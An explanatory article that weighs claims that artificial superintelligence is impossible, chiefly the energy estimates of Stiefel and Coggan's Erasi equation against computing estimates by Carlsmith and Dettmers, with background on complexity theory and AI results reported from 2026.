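# Obstacles to artificial superintelligence: computing requirements, quantum computing and the integrated nature of human intelligence

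## The arguments and the terms they use

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a hypothetical machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the debate about ASI assumes that such a machine can exist, and concerns when it will arrive and whether people could control it. A smaller group of writers argues that superintelligence is impossible, either permanently or with today's tools. Their arguments fall into three groups.

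One group of arguments concerns computing power and energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb, and computers that imitate its workings use far more. The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan quantify the difference using what they call the Erasi equation, and conclude that an ASI on present hardware would consume orders of magnitude more energy than an industrialised country has available.

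Quantum computers might supply the computing power that ordinary chips lack. Their units of information can hold combinations of 0 and 1, which for some tasks allows much faster methods than any known for ordinary computers. Grabowska and Gunia argue that quantum computers would not provide this power, because they face the same mathematical limits on computation as ordinary ones. A related argument is that if the mind depends on quantum effects, an ordinary computer may be unsuitable for building one.

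The remaining arguments are about what intelligence is, so faster chips would not answer them. In many forecasts of superintelligence, engineers build a capacity for reasoning by itself and then enlarge it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that reasoning can be separated from the rest of the mind, because she thinks human reasoning depends on emotion, desire and a sense of self.

### What a superintelligence has to beat

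Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves some doubt about which humans it must surpass. In 1998 he described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, but in 2014 he referred more loosely to the cognitive performance of humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher standard by requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people.

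The standard chosen for superintelligence greatly affects what someone would have to build. Suppose a machine does the thinking of one competent adult and fills one cabinet of computers. If the standard is one person, a modest improvement would be enough. If it is an organisation of ten thousand people, a crude count gives ten thousand cabinets, and for all of humanity it gives about eight billion. If the standard is the best expert in each field, counting cabinets doesn't help, because a thousand competent adults do not add up to one great mathematician, and the machine itself has to be better. An energy bill that looks modest for one person becomes absurd for all of humanity, so the first thing to check in any such calculation is which standard its author chose.

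Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but its definitions differ even more. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the status of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, includes four. OpenAI's definition is based on the economic value of the work a system can do, the AI researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently it learns, Google DeepMind's on its profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on how much it speeds up research. A model can meet one definition but not another, so a claim that AGI has arrived means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term for a book title in the early 2000s, and his circle learned only afterwards that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI”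 is imminent*, observes that the term began as technical vocabulary and that its meaning has since shifted.

### Three strengths of claim

"Superintelligence is impossible" can mean that it is impossible in principle, impossible with present technology, or only slow or costly to achieve. Writers often shift between these meanings, and ordinary speech encourages this. For example, people call it impossible to factor a thousand-digit number on an ordinary computer. The task is possible in principle, because any laptop could do it by trying one divisor after another, given vastly more time than the universe has existed. But nobody can complete it with present machines and known methods, and a good enough new method would make it merely costly.

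A claim that artificial superintelligence is impossible in principle covers every machine anyone could ever build. It needs a proof from mathematics or physics, or an argument that the idea of a superintelligent machine is confused. Few arguments meet that standard, and a single working counterexample would refute the claim.

To call artificial superintelligence impossible with present technology is to say that it cannot be built with a particular set of tools, such as silicon chips, existing power grids and known ways of training AI. Such a claim can be correct and then stop being true when somebody invents a better chip. It may also apply to only one approach. Proof that a brain simulation (a computer model that reproduces the physical activity of neurons) is beyond current resources would not rule out functional equivalence, which means doing what a brain does by any internal process.

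Claims about cost go out of date fastest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. The estimate also applies only to what AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might each need much more computing, and a superintelligence would presumably be one of them.

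### Operations, watts and joules

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers in a computer, such as a single multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the amount of work in a computation, while FLOP/s, the number performed per second, measures a computer's speed. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s have a combined speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and if they never idled, they would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in four months.

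Joules and watts differ in the same way. A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of use, one joule per second. A brain at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules in a day. A claim that a machine would need more power than a country can generate is about watts, and spreading the work over a longer time could avoid that problem. It would not help if the obstacle were the total energy of the computation, which is measured in joules.

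Estimates in this field differ so much that authors compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Genewein and colleagues use the same unit for growth in computing. By their figures, computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and each year's new algorithms need about a third as much computing as the previous year's to reach the same performance. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year of "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to go from one cabinet in the earlier example to more than eight billion.

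The three factors affect energy use differently, though. Higher spending buys more chips, which draw more power. Only chips that do more work per joule and algorithms that need fewer operations reduce the energy a given task takes.

It also matters whether an estimate is for training a model or for running it. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, on large amounts of data until it performs well. Training takes a set amount of computing per model, however many people then use it, while running the model, called inference, takes more computing with every use. A country might have the resources for one enormous training run and still be unable to power a billion copies of the result. Algorithms can also improve at different rates for training and inference. Genewein and colleagues give gains of three- to sixfold a year for training, and about threefold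 for running models whose parameters are public.

### What computers cannot solve, and what takes them too long

No amount of computing can solve certain problems. The standard proof uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. It is slow, but with enough time it can carry out any procedure that a modern computer can. A problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve it.

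The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It is not computable. If a program H could do this correctly every time, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D runs for ever; if H answers "runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H answers, so H is wrong about D and a program that is always correct cannot exist.

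This is impossibility in principle, but the proof rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Programmers can still prove that particular programs stop. The proof puts machines at a disadvantage to people only if people can compute what no Turing machine can. Such an ability would be hypercomputation, and nobody has shown that anything in nature has it.

Other problems are computable but would take too many steps to solve in practice. Computer scientists look at how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the problem. Polynomial growth is no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n², while exponential growth is like that of 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would only raise the size it could handle in the same time from 100 to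 about 110. A problem is intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any polynomial.

Many problems that matter in practice seem to be intractable, although nobody has proved it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast general method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for all of NP. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

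The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places, is NP-hard. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts a case in which Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. By June researchers had shown that no other tour could be even a hundredth of one per cent shorter. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, they proved that his tour was the shortest. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, which means finding exact answers for the hardest inputs of each size. It doesn't rule out solving a particular input exactly, even a huge one, or finding nearly perfect answers much sooner. An argument against AI that starts from NP-hardness therefore has to show that intelligence requires exact answers in the worst case, even though people get by on typical cases and good guesses.

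An NP-hard problem need not take exponential time either. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential-time hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. In the algorithm that Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, the exponent grows in proportion to n·(log log n)/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n. The running time is still far above any polynomial, and the saving is tiny at realistic sizes. For a million variables, the factor that multiplies n is about 0.97, using logarithms to base 2 and leaving out any constant. The post's author had not checked the proof. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two computer scientists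 who proposed the conjecture were helping to organise an independent review.

Other results from the same months point towards hardness. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs establish a minimum number of arithmetic operations for computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. This minimum is more than polynomial but less than exponential. Two days after the release, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP itself was not far off. Such a proof would establish that NP-hard problems are intractable, which is now only strongly suspected.

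### AI systems in late 2026

The best AI systems now solve mathematical problems that leading specialists could not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI systems are less reliable on long practical tasks. Huxiu reported that in September GPT-6 Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but reached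 80% only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

Whether any of this amounts to AGI is in dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch of GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) calls the model "proto-AGI" because the public evidence does not show robust human-level ability across the full range of real life. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. AI also has gaps in desk work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter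 stretches of real research than benchmarks suggest. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. Musk's announcement was premature by Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually all domains.

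## The energy argument of Stiefel and Coggan

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) start from the power consumption of one large brain simulation, scale it up to a machine that surpasses humanity, and compare the result with the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan consider ASI impossible to build with today's semiconductors, but they "do not believe that it is impossible in principle", and they disagree with Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, who argue that only living things can have goals of their own. Stiefel and Coggan suggest that a machine made of large organic molecules might compute as efficiently as a brain. They used stronger words in an earlier preprint, calling the energy problem a "hard limit" and claiming that it "will prevent" the emergence of a superintelligence. In the journal version, they call it "a significant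 if not insurmountable barrier".

### From a piece of mouse cortex to a human brain

The simulation comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme to reconstruct a whole mouse brain in software, including its cells and many of their molecules. The project's model of 10 million cortical neurons drew about 270 kW and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, making it about 30,000 times slower than living tissue. Running at 270 kW for eight hours (28,800 seconds) uses 7.8 × 10⁹ joules for one simulated second of activity in a piece of mouse cortex.

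Stiefel and Coggan assume that the power required grows in proportion to the number of neurons simulated. A mouse brain has about 10⁸ neurons, ten times as many as the simulation, so simulating it would take 2.7 MW. A human brain has about 10¹¹, so simulating it would take 2.7 GW, and one second of thought would require 7.8 × 10¹³ joules. They put the consumption of a real human brain at 12 watts, somewhat below the usual figure of 20, so it uses 12 joules for the same second of thought.

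A power supply of 2.7 GW is feasible, since three large nuclear reactors produce roughly that much. But the simulation would run 28,800 times slower than a living brain, so a simulated person would take 79 years to think through a single day. If the work divides perfectly among extra processors, running the simulation in real time would take 28,800 times as many of them and about 78,000 GW. In February 2022 the United States could generate about 1,200 GW, so simulating one brain in real time would take some 65 times the country's capacity.

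Stiefel and Coggan regard their estimate as a lower bound because the Blue Brain model leaves out much of what cells do, including much of the processing in neurons' branches, and learning would require more computing. They also note that part of the brain's 12 watts goes to upkeep rather than computation. This makes the brain look even more efficient but does not increase the simulation's estimated energy use.

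Their own figures also give a reason to lower the estimate. The Blue Brain computer supplied about 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 270 kW, or 5.4 billion operations per joule. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 MW, or 80 billion per joule. If the simulation ran equally well on Frontier, every result would fall by a factor of about 15, but one simulated brain would still need more than four times the capacity of the United States.

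### The Erasi equation

To get from one brain to a superintelligence, Stiefel and Coggan multiply four quantities:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power of one human brain, and f is how many times more efficient a brain is than a computer. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the ASI must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. E(brain) and the result are both in watts, despite the letter E. Erasi stands for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence".

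Stiefel and Coggan give f as 2.7 × 10¹³. For G they use the world's population, 8 billion, because they think human achievements come from groups more than from individuals. They set s at 3 because people often compare the gap between an ASI and humans to that between humans and great apes, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. The result is 12 × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 = 7.78 × 10²⁴ W, or about 6.5 trillion times US generating capacity. In a more optimistic version, the ASI has to surpass only one person, so G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W, about 800 times US capacity.

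The multiplication is correct, but the value of f does not follow from the paper's inputs. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives an efficiency gap of 2.25 × 10⁸ before any correction for speed. Stiefel and Coggan give 9 × 10⁸, four times as much, without explaining the difference. A brain that used 3 watts would produce the published number, but their equation uses 12. They then multiply by the slowdown of 3 × 10⁴, so their result is also about four times too large. Dividing the 7.8 × 10¹³ joules of simulated thought by the 12 joules of real thought gives about 6.5 × 10¹².

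This factor of four does not change the conclusion. With the lower value of f, an ASI that surpasses one person needs 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W, about 200 times US capacity. One that surpasses all of humanity needs about 1.6 trillion times US capacity.

Because f is the simulation's power divided by the brain's power, multiplying it by the brain's power gives back the simulation's power, about 78 million MW. The real brain's efficiency therefore cancels out, and the equation reduces to the power needed to simulate one brain multiplied by the number of brains wanted.

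The larger result comes mostly from counting all 8 billion brains in full, including those of infants and people who are asleep. Stiefel and Coggan accept that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one, but they don't try to find the right factor. The one-person figure is closer to Bostrom's definition and is the one a critic has to address.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

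The argument so far estimates the energy needed to simulate brains. To extend the estimate to a superintelligence, Stiefel and Coggan must also assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only by doing a comparable amount of computation, of comparable complexity, in the same time. They give the analogy of an ox and a car, which are built differently but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

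Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must perform the same amount of computation. Their main reason is the complexity of single neurons. A "neuron" in an ordinary AI system adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. A living neuron also processes signals in its branches, and its response depends on its proteins, its active genes and its supply of energy. They write that simplified units will "certainly not suffice", and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming because clever algorithms are "neither robust, flexible nor adaptable". By the same reasoning, they discount AI's successes in limited domains. In 2023 they thought that even building a footpath took more computation than any AI system could manage.

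Evolution offers some support for the premise. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, point out that natural selection eliminates organisms that chronically use more energy than they take in. Brains use a lot of energy, so if far less computation would do the same job, one might expect brains to have evolved to do without the rest.

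The comparison with the ox is weaker than it looks, because pulling a cart takes a fixed amount of work whatever pulls it, while no known law fixes the number of operations needed to think. Even in arithmetic, the number depends on the method. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations.

The gap becomes enormous when one machine simulates the mechanism of another. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an online essay, gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop's processor can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator's chip as the calculator multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude.

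Carlini (2025), in *Gate-level emulation of an Intel 4004 in 4004 bytes of C*, describes a real program of nearly this kind. It simulates about 200,000 logic gates, the small switching circuits that make up a chip, and together they reproduce the electronics of an early desk calculator. On a modern computer, the simulated chip carries out a few hundred instructions per second. The same computer can do billions of additions per second directly, so simulating the gates is millions of times slower. Carlini wrote the program to be short, for a contest, and somebody could presumably write a faster one. Simulating each transistor separately would be slower still.

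The computing power needed also depends on how exact the copy has to be. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. According to the same essay, a programmer who wanted a perfect software copy struggled to run it at full speed on a 3,000 MHz computer. Imperfect copies that played the same games worked well on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s.

Simpler models of neurons can similarly reduce the computation needed. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, compares two such models. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate a millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich's model, which leaves out the currents, takes 13 FLOP and may be enough to reproduce the right behaviour. The argument from evolution doesn't remove this difference. Natural selection has kept down the energy a brain uses,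 which differs from the energy a computer needs to calculate what the brain's molecules are doing. The molecules need no extra energy to follow the laws of physics, while the computer has to calculate each step.

Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 million MW. Sandberg replied that it "is a mistake" to assume that a person and a machine need the same energy for a cognitive task. His example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 12 watts, the person's brain uses about 43,000 joules in that hour. A 150-watt laptop processor would use 0.15 joules even if it took a millisecond. Based on the Blue Brain figures, a computer that sorted the list by simulating the person's brain would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ joules.

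Sorting is the kind of limited task that Stiefel and Coggan exclude, and the calculator example has a similar weakness. We can tell which parts of a calculator to ignore because we know it is for arithmetic, but nobody knows which details of a neuron matter for intelligence. The essay with the calculator example includes a guess that using the brain's methods directly would save a factor of about 100 over simulating neurons, but its author admits having no justification for the number.

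Still, a thousandfold saving would bring the one-person estimate down to 9.7 × 10¹¹ W, which is below US generating capacity. With the corrected value of f, it would be about a fifth of that capacity. Stiefel and Coggan consider a saving of this size from leaving out precise biological detail, but they write that it would "only reduce, but not solve" the problem. The machine would be extremely expensive, but the country's existing power stations could run it.

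### What AI systems use per answer

Existing AI systems are a partial test of the premise, because they do some of the things people do with their brains but are not biological simulations. Researchers usually give the energy per answer in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, enough to run a 12-watt brain for five minutes.

Studies disagree about what to count. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) proposes measuring every component that serves a request, not just the AI chips. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, lists Google's result as 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, including 0.14 Wh for the chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain how the company calculated it. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways,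 and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) calculates a median of 0.31 Wh for large models from the speed and power of the hardware.

Harder requests use more energy. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a coding agent calls a model many times during one job.

| Task | Energy | Time a 12 W brain runs on it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 1.2 minutes | Google's measurement |
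| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 1.7 minutes | Altman's statement |
| Query 15 times longer than usual | 3.91 Wh | 20 minutes | Model by Oviedo and colleagues |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 24 minutes | Median of modelled estimates in Bahi |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 12.5 hours | Analysts' estimates from token counts in Bahi |

Only the first of these figures is a measurement. The figure for coding agents is the least certain, because analysts calculated it from the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and an assumed energy per token.

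Energy figures for a typical request can also mislead about total use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. In their model, multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts that users type understates present use by a factor of about 3.4, and use in a 2030 scenario by a factor of about 15.

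An error of that size matters to a university's energy budget, but it is tiny compared with the gap in the Erasi equation. On Stiefel and Coggan's inputs, simulating one second of human thought takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ Wh. That is enough energy to answer 90 billion median Gemini prompts or, at Bahi's figure, to complete about 140 million coding tasks.

For writing, answering questions and a good deal of programming, the premise looks false. Machines do this work, though not always well, with the energy a human brain uses in minutes or hours. The figures exclude the energy used in training, but so does the Erasi equation, which covers only running the machine. The figures also come from everyday use, and the mathematical proofs of late 2026 may have taken far more energy per result.

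A general intelligence wouldn't necessarily need so little energy. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that these are still limited domains, and that the missing abilities are the ones that need a lot of energy. Chiel and colleagues make a related point, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that many tasks people find easy are extremely hard for machines. But the Erasi figures can be right only if the missing abilities need trillions of times as much energy as the ones machines already have. Sandberg made this argument against Krauss in 2016, when the best example was speech recognition. He wrote that recognising speech takes up only a small part of a brain, but "it is hardly 10⁻¹¹ of a brain".

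The premise also risks being true by definition. If using less computation is enough to make a system a shortcut, and so not truly intelligent, then no machine could refute Stiefel and Coggan. Their conclusion would then no longer apply to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which depends on how well a machine performs, not on how much it computes.

No independent researchers seem to have published a reply to the 2023 paper. Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, returned to the equation in February 2026 and described its result as the energy needed for "mimicking the human brain", which is a fair description. They also judged that the progress attributed to Agent 4, the superintelligence in the fictional forecast AI 2027, is "very likely physically impossible with current chip architectures" because of the energy it would need. But Agent 4 develops from language models like today's and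 does not simulate a brain, so the Erasi figures apply to it only if equal intelligence requires equal computation.

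## How much computing a brain's work would take

Stiefel and Coggan estimated the computing needed to imitate the brain's cells. Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how much would be enough to do what a brain does, by any method. He wrote his report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

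Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. A builder could work out how many bricks would replace that much steel. That number would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, his figures are budgets that should be large enough, and the true minimum could be lower than all of them.

### Carlsmith's four methods

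Carlsmith gives most weight to counting the brain's mechanisms. He assumes that processes inside a cell affect a person's performance only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts from about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal one another.

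A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires, which gives the same range for the whole brain. The upper end would be enough to run a simple version of the Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to think unnecessary.

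Learning and the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, might add to the total. Carlsmith is unsure about learning but doubts that the other signals add much, because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Modelling each neuron in detail could raise the total more. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes research in which an artificial network needed seven layers of 128 units each to imitate one type of neuron. Carlsmith accepts that models this demanding could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the research shows only that this much computing is enough to imitate a neuron, and a model that needs less computing might work as well.

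Carlsmith also scaled up from tasks that machines already do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much computing. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up", and his other cases run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Scaling up from the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much of the retina's work the model covers.

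The brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests an upper limit on the computing needed to match it. The Landauer limit is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can dissipate at a given temperature, and 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary chips erase bits as they do arithmetic, so an ideal computer of this kind running on the brain's power could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 10¹⁹ with multipliers designed like today's. A machine could need more than this, because in theory a brain could do complicated computations with very few erasures. Carlsmith thinks that unlikely, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that the requirement is no higher.

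Carlsmith only sketches the fourth method, which compares how fast information moves around brains and computers, and he gives two estimates that he did not check. By one rough comparison, the brain does no better than a single V100, a chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The other estimate, by the research group AI Impacts, is 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Several of these estimates fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, but all of them are uncertain because so little is known about what brain circuits do. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also warns that the people he interviewed may have been more sympathetic than most to low figures. Much of the disagreement he found was about the burden of proof. Some experts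 started from simple models and asked for evidence that more detail matters, while others started from the brain's full complexity and asked for evidence that any of it can be left out.

### Dettmers's estimate is a million times higher

In a blog post, the AI researcher Dettmers (2015) estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He argued that a single neuron resembles a whole convolutional network, a type of AI system used to recognise images. His main evidence was 2013 research showing that dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, produce their own spikes and so process information before it reaches the cell body.

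His total is the product

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5)

The first two numbers are the number of neurons in a brain and the number of times each fires per second. The first bracket is 10,000 synapses per neuron over five time steps, and the second is five branches on each of 50 dendrites, also over five time steps. Dettmers chose five because people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

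The weak point is multiplying the brackets together, which counts an operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are not on or near that branch. A program could instead calculate each synapse's effect on its own branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,250 operations rather than Dettmers's 2.5 million. It could also keep a record of the neuron's current state and update that, instead of pairing every recent moment with every other. Together, these changes reduce the total to about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, roughly 6,000 times lower. If neurons also fire once a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, and nothing needs calculating between firings, the total falls to 9 × 10¹⁴.

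Dettmers would object that his figure was already a lower bound. It leaves out the proteins and genes that change how a neuron responds, and he thought it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's. The omitted processes may well matter, but by his own account much of this machinery serves demands that last minutes to hours, and a program needn't recalculate such slow processes 200 times a second.

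The choice of estimate made a large difference to Dettmers's forecast. He put the practical speed of the fastest supercomputer at 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would have to double 21 times to reach his estimate for the brain. Depending on the pace of doubling, that would happen in 2037, 2053 or 2078, and he thought a date after 2100 might be close to right. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the same machine needed less than one doubling.

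### The Erasi equation with a cheaper brain

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put their own assumptions into the Erasi equation. It reduces to the power needed for one brain's work multiplied by the number of brains wanted, so the power is the main assumption to change. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts at the low numerical precision that AI uses. On Carlsmith's central figure, one such chip would do the work of one brain.

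The table keeps Stiefel and Coggan's requirement that an ASI surpass people by a factor of three. Its last row uses Dettmers's estimate, rounded.

| Computing for one brain's work | Three times one person | Three times all of humanity | Humanity row as a share of US capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 21 W | 1.7 × 10¹¹ W | 14% |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.1 kW | 1.7 × 10¹³ W | 14 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 210 kW | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ W | 1,400 times |
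| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2.1 GW | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ W | 14 million times |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine that surpasses one person needs about as much power as an electric kettle. Stiefel and Coggan estimated that the same standard would require 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, or about 460 billion times more power than the kettle. Better chips account for a factor of about 260, and the unexplained error in their value of f accounts for another factor of four. The remaining factor of about 400 million comes from the different estimates of how much computing the work takes. Their simulation figures imply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s for a human brain in real time, far above even Dettmers's estimate.

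A machine also needs memory, and Carlsmith's figures assume that it has all it can use. He notes that Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every step. A machine that kept just one byte for each synapse would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Running them all at full power would take 0.9 to 9 MW per brain, thousands of times more than the table suggests, but a single large data centre could still supply it.

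Energy is therefore no longer a convincing obstacle on the one-person standard. Even with Dettmers's estimate, the machine would need less than 0.2% of US generating capacity. The larger totals are out of reach because they require an ASI to equal 8 billion separate brains. If it had to match an organisation of 10,000 people three times over, it would need 21 MW at Carlsmith's central figure, the same as the Frontier supercomputer. Someone who thinks that only a detailed copy of the brain can be intelligent would not accept this argument. Three times the computing also would not necessarily make a machine three times as clever.

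### The cost of finding the right system

A chip that could run a human-level system is of little use until somebody trains such a system, and training takes far more computing than running the system once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

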